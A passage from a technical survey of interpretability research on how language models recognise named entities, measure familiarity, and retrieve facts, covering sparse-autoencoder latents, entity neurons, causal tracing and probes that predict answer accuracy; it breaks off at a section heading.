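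A latent may instead respond to a small set of trigger words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined top-ranked candidates for latents that represent reasoning. For 30–78% of them, depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the latent's total activation. Latents that have to work on players, films, cities and songs alike are less likely to depend on a few trigger words, but Ferrando and colleagues' method does not rule this out. A forum project, *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, aims to trace the circuit behind a known-entity latent and compute which inputs would activate it. Any shared trigger words would be easy to spot in the resulting list of names.

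The unknown-entity latent is active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", although a reader would guess who is meant. *When the Text Is Silent* found that three recent models reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the intended public figures. Gemma 2 was not one of those models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an "unknown" signal at the entity point could reflect an odd spelling even when the model goes on to identify the person.

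### Measuring familiarity without labels

One way to avoid the problem of labels is to use a measure that doesn't need them. Brzezinka's study of Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, measures how evenly activity is spread across the neurons in an MLP layer. The idea is that retrieving a memory should concentrate activity in relatively few neurons, while an unfamiliar name should leave it more spread out.

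The first step is to square each neuron's activation, a_i, and divide it by the total, which gives that neuron's share of the activity:

p_i = a_i² ÷ Σ a_j²

Two measures then summarise the shares. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons dominate, and the entropy, S, is high when many neurons contribute:

IPR = Σ p_i²

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons. In this invented example with four neurons, the squared activations add up to 25 in both rows.

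| Activations | Shares | IPR | Effective neurons | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.39 |

In real models, a few neurons have very large activations whatever the input, and they would dominate both measures. Brzezinka therefore capped the largest 1% of activations at the 99th percentile value. The readings come from the prompt point, because a rare string of letters can disturb the activations at the entity point regardless of what the model has learned.

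The study used 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 fabricated names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. At its best layer, the better of the two measures separated famous names from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00 across all four models and categories. A linear probe, which unlike the two measures needs labels, reached 0.99–1.00. The result holds even for the smallest model, which rarely gave fully correct answers about the famous athletes.

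These measures can be computed without labels, but choosing the best layer and the better measure requires them. When Brzezinka made these choices using half of the athletes and tested them on the other half, the average AUROC was still 0.93–0.97. The choice of cut-off also matters. In the smallest model, the entropy of the best layer separated famous from fabricated athletes with an AUROC of about 0.95 when the largest 1% of activations were cut. When the largest 5% were cut, the same layer did no better than guessing, although another layer reached 0.91. Familiarity clearly affects how activity is spread, but no single layer and setting reliably shows it.

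The signal also seems to be widespread in the model. The probe performed close to its best from about a fifth of the way through the layers onward. Brzezinka also ranked attention heads by how well the spread of their attention separated famous from fabricated names, and only one or two heads were in the top 20 for all four kinds of name. This is compatible with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a single latent can carry much of the signal, because a change in one direction can affect many later components.

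### Famous, obscure and invented names

Fabricated names may differ from famous ones in form as well as familiarity. The obscure-real names help separate the effects of form and familiarity. This table gives the results for athletes, with a baseline that uses only the number of tokens in the name.

| Contrast | Better of IPR and entropy | Number of tokens alone |
|---|---|---|
| Famous against fabricated | 0.95–0.98 | 0.61–0.68 |
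| Famous against obscure-real | 0.97–1.00 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Obscure-real against fabricated | 0.70–0.82 | 0.52–0.64 |

The second row is the best evidence that the measures track familiarity. Both groups contain only real names, so the oddness of invented names cannot explain the difference. The separation is at least as good as in the first row for three of the four models.

The third row shows that the signal reflects more than familiarity. The models have almost no information about either group, so a pure familiarity signal should score close to 0.5. Invented names may have a subtle oddity of form that affects the activations. Alternatively, the obscure athletes, or the first names and surnames they share with other people, may be slightly familiar to the models. Brzezinka treats 0.70–0.82 as an upper limit on how much the form of the name contributes to the first contrast.

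The lower end of that range may be noise, since the smallest model's score of 0.70 is no higher than some scores from shuffled labels. The 7B and 11B models' scores of 0.82 and 0.81 are less likely to be noise, but they are still too low for a reliable judgment of whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a real person.

A difference in how questions are worded can also look like a difference between kinds of name. A probe fitted to one of the three groups of people worked almost perfectly on the other two, with an AUROC of 0.985–0.998. Transfer between people and cities was much worse in some models, with an AUROC as low as 0.64. But the Polish prompt asked "who is" about people and "what is" about cities. When Brzezinka used "What do you know about…?" for both, a probe fitted to writers separated famous from fabricated cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model. A probe fitted to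 cities still did less well on writers, at 0.82–0.98, and the reason is unclear.

### A scale of popularity

Testing whether the signal rises steadily with popularity is harder than testing whether it separates a national hero from an invented person. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) used 240 fabricated Polish names and 1,200 real ones, and divided the real names into ten equal groups by their page views on Polish Wikipedia over 12 months. Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular groups from the fabricated names, then checked whether its scores ranked the real names in the same order as their page views.

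The table gives the rank correlations for twelve models from four families. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings have the same order, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

| Family | Training | Probe | Better of IPR and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Built for Polish | 0.35–0.57 | 0.37–0.43 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Existing models trained further on Polish | 0.28–0.36 | 0.00–0.28 |
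| Gemma-4 (2 models) | Multilingual | 0.09 | 0.11–0.19 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | Multilingual | 0.00–0.11 | 0.04–0.16 |

Size made much less difference than Polish training. The largest Qwen3 model has 14 billion parameters and scored 0.11 with the probe, while the smallest Bielik model has 1.5 billion and scored 0.35. But models in the same family share much of their training, so this is closer to a comparison of four cases than of twelve.

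The PLLuM models provide better evidence, because two of them can be compared with their base models. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 for the model based on Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 for the one based on Llama 3.1. The architecture, tokenizer and size stayed the same, so exposure to Polish text is the most likely cause.

Spelling is a bigger problem in this study than in the one on Bielik alone, because most of the real names are not famous. In separating 240 real names from 80 fabricated ones, the probe scored 0.934 for Bielik 11B, 0.903 for PLLuM 12B, 0.871 for Gemma-4 12B and 0.859 for Qwen3 14B. A classifier given only short sequences of letters from the names scored 0.786. The probes scored 0.07–0.15 higher, so they had information that this classifier lacked.

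The probes may not be detecting familiarity with the individual. A language model has been trained on far more Polish names than a small classifier has, and it may be better at detecting whether a name looks real. The baseline of 0.786 is therefore only a minimum for what the form of a name can reveal. This matters most for Gemma-4 and Qwen3, whose probes separated real from fabricated names fairly well but hardly distinguished popular names from obscure ones. These probes may mainly have detected that a name looks like a real Polish name. Polish page views may also be a poor guide to what was in these two families' training data.

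The IPR and entropy measures reached only 0.66–0.75 on the same real and fabricated names, worse than the spelling classifier. But a good familiarity signal should do badly on this test if the model has barely encountered many of the real names. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well a signal tracks familiarity, and it is more informative to compare real names the model has seen often with real names it has seen rarely.

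### Changing the language of the question

If the signal reflects familiarity with the name, it should change little when the rest of the question is in another language. Brzezinka tested this in four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models, using the famous, obscure-real and fabricated names from the earlier study. She trained a probe on questions in either Polish ("Kim jest") or English ("Who is") and tested it on the same names in the other language. The probe kept 96–101% of its AUROC for distinguishing famous from fabricated names, and 92–100% for distinguishing famous from obscure-real ones.

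Testing a probe on the same names it was trained on overstates how well it transfers. When Brzezinka used different names for training and testing, the Bielik models kept 98–100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 models kept only 74–93%. The names were always in Polish, so the experiment shows that the signal persists when the surrounding words change, but not that it is independent of language. Asking in English did not strengthen the signal in Gemma-4, which suggests that the signal is weak because of the Polish names rather than difficulty with Polish questions.

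Two other studies found similar stability, but neither separates familiarity from retrieval. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found that a signal for whether a model knows something lies in the middle and upper-middle layers and transfers between languages. It measured this signal on whole questions, so the signal could reflect whether the model can answer them. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* found that asking in Chinese instead of English changed no group's recognition rate by more than 0.04. It counts a name as recognised only if the model gives a specific correct fact, so this result mainly shows that the model can retrieve the fact in either language.

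### How often the name appeared in training

Page views are only a proxy for how often a name appears in a model's training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this proxy using the OLMo models, whose training text is public. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens. The average rank correlation between mentions and page views was 0.76. But the sample combined the most-mentioned and least-mentioned names of each type and left out the middle, which tends to raise the correlation. The correlation was 0.41 among the most-mentioned names and 0.10 among the least-mentioned.

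Given these figures, even a perfect record of how often a model had seen each name might correlate only moderately with page views, so Bielik 11B's 0.57 in the Polish results could reflect a much closer relation to exposure. Among obscure names, page views may be almost unrelated to exposure, so a flat result there is not good evidence that the signal is absent.

Models' outputs also contain information about how often they have seen a name. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly asked OLMo which of two names was more popular and turned its choices into a ranking. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the ranking correlated at 0.80 with the number of mentions. Among the least-mentioned names the correlation was 0.31, which is weak but three times the correlation for page views. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that models learning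 to compare two entities go through a phase in which they tend to choose the one they have seen more often. They learn to compare the true values only if their training includes enough examples of the task. So a model can use exposure as a shortcut even when the question is about something else.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the effect of exposure inside the model. They studied whether a simple formula can approximate how a model gets from a subject to an attribute:

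o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector for the subject in a middle layer, o is the vector from which the model produces the answer, and W and b are fixed for each relation. For the relation between musicians and their instruments, the same W and b should lead from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Cat Stevens to the guitar. To test the formula, Merullo and colleagues used it to edit one subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as saying that Miles Davis plays the guitar. A relation's score is the share of these edits that worked.

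Across relations in the OLMo models, this score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and attribute appeared together in training (0.82) than with how often the subject appeared at all (0.66). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average score exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subjects and attributes had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a similar-sized model, and 4,000 for the smallest OLMo model. Whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training made no difference.

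A model can retrieve facts without a good linear approximation of the relation. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given examples, but the linear approximation scored only 44% for that relation. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

Merullo and colleagues could also roughly estimate from a model's internals how often a term appeared in its training text. They fitted a predictor to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, whose training text they treated as unknown. Its estimates of how often attributes appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities of its answers. The estimates could depend heavily on which fact they came from. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times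 in GPT-J's training text. The predictor estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

These results suggest that seeing a name and seeing a fact about it affect a model in partly different ways. The evidence is indirect because the correlations compare whole relations, and subjects that appear often also tend to appear often with their attributes. A more direct test would be to look for known-entity latents in OLMo and check whether they track how often the name appears or how often particular facts about it appear.

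## How a model retrieves an attribute of a named entity

Merullo and colleagues' formula approximates how a model gets from a subject to an attribute, but it does not identify the parts of the model that do the work. Consider the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model should complete with "basketball". According to research from 2022 and 2023, mostly on GPT-2 and models of similar age, this takes five steps:

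1. Early attention layers copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".
2. MLP layers at that position add information associated with the whole name.
3. Information about the relation, "plays the sport of", reaches the last position.
4. Attention heads bring the sport from the name to the last position.
5. The remaining layers raise or lower the score of "basketball" relative to other answers.

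The first two steps happen at the entity point, before the model has processed the relation. Familiarity signals also appear there, so a measurement at that point could reflect recognition of the name, the facts the model has already gathered about it, or both.

### Causal tracing

The first clear evidence that the name's last token matters came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the name, which usually ruins the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. If P is the probability of the right answer, then

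total effect = P(normal) − P(noise)

indirect effect = P(noise, one vector restored) − P(noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring only the MLP contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

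The noise destroys all information about the name, so restoring a vector might bring back recognition of the subject, the attribute, or both. Causal tracing alone therefore cannot show whether these MLP layers supply the fact or only identify the subject for later layers. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) note in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* that noise may also make a model behave artificially.

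Meng and colleagues also edited a single MLP layer to insert new facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But training one layer on the new fact in the ordinary way achieved 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the old fact.

The pattern recurs in other models, with differences. In GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the last token of the name, probably because they assemble the name from its pieces. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma 2 2B and found that MLP layers were more important than attention by the widest margin in layers 3–10. Ferrando and colleagues' scores for known-entity latents in the same model peaked at a similar depth. This match would be expected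 if those latents respond to the information that MLP layers add to a familiar name, but it doesn't show that they do.

### What the model adds to a name

A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda (2023) examined the first two steps in Pythia 2.8B, an open model. They used 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football, and kept only those whose sport the model predicted with more than 50% probability.

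For two-token names, the model's first two layers, numbered 0 and 1, mostly add the tokens' vectors together in a form that distinguishes first names from surnames. The sport is not yet easy to read from this sum, but MLP layers 2–6 make it readable, and by layer 6 a linear classifier identifies it with about 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly when the output of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards was replaced with its average, so by layer 2 the last token of the name already has most of the information it needs from the other tokens.

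The researchers also gave the model only an athlete's name and could still read out the sport, with slightly lower accuracy. The model therefore looks up an athlete's sport even when nothing in the prompt calls for it. The researchers could not trace the lookup to particular neurons.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied a wider range of facts using the logit lens. A model normally converts its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to vectors from earlier layers. In GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens at the end of "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The model had added related words, including some that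 don't apply to him.

In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the end of a name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the MLP contributions from ten consecutive early layers cut this share by about 88%, while removing the attention contributions cut it by less than 30%. However, as *PatchLens* explains, the logit lens shows what information a vector contains, not what the model will use, and a token that ranks first in one layer may rank lower in a later one.

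### How the question selects one attribute

To find out when information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to earlier ones, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

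That information often includes the answer itself. In GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the eventual answer as its top token for 68.2% of questions. When the researchers blocked attention to the name, the figure fell to 30.2%. At the name, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so attention does more than copy the most prominent word from there. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked a token of the name to the answer, so attention heads themselves seem to store some of the facts. Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so their results describe successful retrieval.

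Other heads contribute without using the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified relation heads, which respond to the words for the relation and promote answers of the right kind. In a prompt about an athlete's sport, they would raise the scores of several sports, whoever the athlete is. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the heads' contributions roughly add up, as in this invented example for Michael Jordan, who played for Chicago.

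| Contribution to the score | basketball | baseball | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the name | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| From the relation | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The name alone would favour "Chicago", and the relation alone would favour the two sports equally. Together they favour "basketball". If the name were unfamiliar and contributed nothing, the model would still tend to name a sport, which helps explain why wrong answers can sound plausible.

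### Neurons for famous names

Neuroscientists have long debated whether a person might have a "grandmother cell", a neuron that represents one particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for an equivalent, which they call an entity cell. They took 200 popular entities and recorded the activations of MLP neurons at the entity point in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They standardised each activation against 399 generic prompts to get a value z, then ranked the neurons by

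S = (mean of z)² ÷ (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores high if it is strongly and consistently active across prompts about one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

The ranking is fragile because it used only two prompts per entity. A neuron with z values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A much less active neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores about 906 because its two values are so close. The score also does not measure whether the neuron is inactive on other names. Experiments that change the neurons' activity provide better evidence.

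Yona and colleagues first suppressed each cell by multiplying its activation by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3 on the cell for Barack Obama, a score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 had a similarly specific effect without disrupting the model in general. But a negative multiplier reverses the cell's contribution instead of removing it, and the reversed signal could cancel information from other neurons. The results at −3 therefore do not show that recall would fail if the cell were inactive.

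They then tried to restore facts without the name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at that position to the average for all the entities, and activated a single cell. They tested the 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's top five tokens when the name was present. Activating the matching cell brought the right answer into the top five for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell and 1.8% for the average vector alone. The researchers picked the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, which probably inflates the 63.3%, but the gap is large.

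The most natural interpretation of this result is that the cell identifies the entity and so gives the model access to the facts it has stored. A general sign that a name is familiar could not produce the result, because the other entity's cell also belonged to a famous name. The cell doesn't need to contain the facts, since later layers can still supply them.

The identification is imperfect, though. Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. These cells may respond partly to the last word of the name, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells.

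Yona and colleagues measured answers but not familiarity, and they tested only popular entities. It would be useful to suppress a cell and check whether a known-entity latent still activates. If it did, but the model could no longer retrieve facts about the entity, the intervention would have separated familiarity from retrieval.

The results were much weaker outside Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-trained version, which had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B gave mixed results, and four models from other families gave these:

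| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, cells that restored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, suppressing an entity cell also impaired recall of the comparison entity, so single-neuron access may be specific to some models. Qwen models also seem unusual in which layers they use for recall. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that the earliest attention layers in Qwen models contribute more to recall than the MLP layers do. This is surprising because entity cells are MLP neurons, but both findings could be true if early attention combines the name's tokens and the cell then responds to the result.

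### The same entity under another name

If an entity cell represents the entity and not a string of letters, it should respond to any name for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. In the four models from other families, the top cell stayed the same in only 30–50% of such tests.

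A model's answer can change with the name used for the subject, so answers are less stable than those examples from Qwen2.5-7B suggest. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called RedirectQA from Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the right article. It pairs 14,672 facts with 15,888 alternative names, so that questions about the same fact differ only in the subject's name. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly called David Guetta a DJ but called Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, an actor. It also gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one, soccer, when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II.

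In a preliminary test on another dataset, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs of questions. This percentage understates how much the model depends on the name, because it was wrong under both names in nearly half of the pairs. Of the 7,106 pairs where it was right under the standard name, it was wrong under the alternative name in 2,821, or 40%.

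Across the 13 models tested on RedirectQA, small spelling changes reduced performance the least, and alternative names and abbreviations reduced it the most. Initialisms such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult. These findings are compatible with the results for entity cells, since most of the Obama variants changed the spelling or phrasing, and "FBI" is at least as common as the full name.

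Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared in the training text of ten of the models. An entity's total frequency, under all its names, predicted accuracy even after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question. This suggests that a model partly shares facts between an entity's names, since only the frequency of the name in the question should matter if the model stored facts separately under each name. For alternative names in Pythia-12B, the partial correlation with accuracy was 0.15 for the entity's total frequency and 0.06 for the name's own frequency. Both are small, and in the largest OLMo 2 model the name's own frequency had the higher correlation, at 0.11 compared with 0.07.

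A model may therefore treat "Jack Back" as unfamiliar even though it can retrieve Guetta's occupation under his usual name. Measuring the Guetta cell on both names would show whether such failures start at recognition or later.

### Where retrieval fails

A wrong answer can arise at the name, as information moves to the last position, or when candidate answers compete. The logit lens can, in principle, distinguish these three cases.

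| Failure | Right answer at the name | Right answer at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Weak enrichment | Never ranks high | Never ranks high |
| Wrong extraction | Ranks high | Never ranks high |
| Stronger competitor | Ranks high | Ranks high, then falls |

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, classified tens of thousands of wrong answers using MLP outputs at the name. If the right answer never ranked in the top 1% of tokens in any MLP layer's output there, they attributed the error to weak enrichment, and otherwise to extraction. By this test, weak enrichment accounted for 22% of errors in Llama 2, 30% in Pythia and 67% in GPT-J. The test doesn't examine the last position, so its extraction category also includes errors in which another candidate outscored the right answer.

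These shares depend on the 1% cut-off, which is generous. In Llama 2 it admits 320 tokens, and the right answer needs to be among them in only one layer, so a common answer such as "English" might qualify for many subjects by chance. Still, the two groups of errors differed in other ways. Errors from weak enrichment tended to involve little-known subjects and nonsensical answers. In extraction errors, the subject was often more strongly linked to the wrong answer than to the right one, as in associated hallucinations. Extraction could also fail because too little attention goes to the name, an effect that Ferrando and colleagues traced to unknown-entity latents.

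A model may have a fact even when enrichment is weak. For example, a question about Jack Back might produce the same reading as a question about someone the model has never encountered, even though the model can retrieve the fact under another name.

Jiang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by studying facts that Llama 2 7B could retrieve. They prompted the model for the same fact in several ways and compared the prompts that succeeded with those that failed. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". For the prompt "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it produced a statement that his field was not clear from the biographical information provided.

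The right answer's probability at the last position usually rose sharply around layer 20 of 32 when the model answered correctly, but usually did not when it answered incorrectly. In the layer where it did best, the right answer ranked first in 31% of failed prompts and 78% of successful ones, averaged over relations. Jiang and colleagues concluded that most of these errors happen because the model never extracts the fact.

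In some prompts that the model answered incorrectly, however, the right answer gained probability at the usual depth and then lost it. On average, MLP layers near the end of the model lowered the right answer's score and raised the wrong answer's. *CoRect* (2026) found a similar reversal when information in the prompt conflicted with the model's memory. In 282 of 500 cases, the right answer ranked first in some layer but was not the final output. Those answers may not have come from memory, so the result shows only that late layers can override an answer that ranked first earlier.

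The wrong answers, by contrast, became prominent under the logit lens only in the last two layers. The tuned lens, a variant that learns a separate conversion for each layer, detected them much earlier, often before the model had finished processing the question. This suggests that many were guesses that did not depend on retrieving anything about the subject.

The subject's popularity had little to do with these failures. In a sample of about 200, the mix of wrong, irrelevant and uncertain responses was similar for obscure and popular subjects. About a fifth of the responses expressed uncertainty, so the model sometimes abstained on facts it could have retrieved with different wording. A familiarity signal would not have caught these mistakes, because the name was the same in the successful and failed prompts.

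The change in the answer's probability across layers was more informative. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on this probability for the token that the model actually produced, so the classifier could be used without the right answer. It separated right from wrong answers with 88% accuracy in Llama 2 7B and 82–88% in three other models. They split their examples at random, so different wordings of one fact could appear in both training and testing, and accuracy on new facts may be lower. *TriLens* (2026) proposes a related detector that measures how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens at each layer.

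## Internal signals that a particular question can be answered

Some predictors of a model's accuracy take only an entity's name, such as Marie Curie, and estimate what share of questions about that entity the model will answer correctly. Answerability signals instead apply to individual questions, and should be high for Curie's place of birth and low for her grandmother's maiden name.

A question-level predictor can do well without distinguishing familiarity with a name from the ability to retrieve a particular fact. Suppose a model gets eight out of ten questions right about a famous person and two out of ten about an obscure one. A score that reflects only fame is the same for all ten questions about each person. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. In 64 of them, the right answer is about the famous person and the wrong one is about the obscure person, so the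 score ranks them correctly. In 4 pairs the reverse is true, and the remaining 32 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (64 + 16) ÷ 100 = 0.80, although the score contains no information about which facts the model can retrieve about either person.

### How much the model knows about a subject

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built an early entity-level predictor called KEEN. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They then averaged the vectors at the entity point from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. From this average, z, the probe computes

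estimated accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a set of learned weights and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Pythia 12B, for example, answered about two thirds of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the ideal estimate for his name would be 0.67.

The study used 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. Across six models, the probe's estimates for new subjects had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with the model's accuracy, compared with 0.25–0.32 for Wikipedia page views. This comparison overstates the probe's advantage, because a few extremely popular subjects can dominate a correlation based on raw page views. In a separate test on biographies that Vicuna 13B had written, page views had a correlation of 0.37 with the share of correct claims. When Gottesman and Geva put page views on a logarithmic scale with a cut-off, the correlation rose to 0.65, almost the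 same as the probe's 0.66. The probe still outperformed page views in their other tests, but page views are only a rough proxy for exposure, so a good familiarity signal might outperform them too.

The probe's estimates also seem to depend on the type of subject. Gottesman and Geva trained another version on the logit lens scores of individual tokens. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised its estimates, while number tokens and fragments of words tended to lower them. Subjects that scored highly for "Players" in Pythia 12B included Aston Villa and AC Milan, and the model was much more accurate about these clubs than about the average subject. A predictor could learn that a model is accurate about football clubs in general without detecting what the model knows about a particular club.

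After Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on text about other subjects, its accuracy on one group of 85 subjects fell from 0.50 to 0.24, but the probe's average estimate hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. When they copied the subjects' vectors from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, nearly all the lost accuracy returned. For these subjects, the probe tracked what the model had encoded rather than what it could retrieve. The researchers picked the 85 because the probe's estimates for them had not followed the model's accuracy, so the example does not show how common the problem is.

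Familiarity could explain much of KEEN's success, and the probe cannot identify which questions the model will get wrong. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it would not show that the model cannot name the military academy he attended.

### Predicting one answer from the question

A probe at the prompt point can use the relation as well as the subject. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested such a probe on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a question, let it answer, and averaged the activations separately for right and wrong answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, w, and the score for a new question is its position along that direction:

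w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w ÷ ‖w‖

Here h is the vector for the new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Training the probe on about 2,560 questions was enough to match the results from the full training set of nearly 50,000.

They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions, then tested it on other kinds of question without further training. For comparison, they trained a classifier on numerical summaries that a separate OpenAI model produced from the question text, and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

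| Test questions | Probe | Question text alone | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

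On TriviaQA, a classifier using only the question text predicted better than the probe in five of the six models. When the kind of question changed, the probe beat the text classifier on birth years and cities in every model, and on medals in all but Qwen 2.5 7B. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's abilities that is missing from the text, or at least information that transfers better.

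That information could still be name familiarity. Within the birth-year test and within the city test, every question asks for the same relation and only the name changes, so a signal that ignored the relation could produce both results. In Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while right answers about the actors Jim Carter and David Keith had some of the lowest scores. The highest-scoring wrong answers included one about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in which the model gave a birth year ten years too late. A familiarity signal would probably rank these people similarly, but a few extreme cases from one model are weak evidence.

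When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each set of questions, most of the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to one another. The directions for people and cities were more similar to each other, and also closer to the TriviaQA direction. A shared familiarity signal would explain this, since only the name varies between questions in each of these two sets.

Arithmetic is the main exception, because a question such as "What is 5 plus 2?" contains no name. The TriviaQA probe must therefore detect something broader than familiarity with people and places, possibly how common the question is, since small numbers appear in text more often than large ones. This signal does not extend to the word problems in GSM8K, where the probe scored close to chance.

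Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions scored lower on average than those the models tried to answer but got wrong. The direction therefore correlates with abstention as well as accuracy, but so would a familiarity signal if models tend to abstain on unfamiliar names.

### Difficulty in general and difficulty for one model

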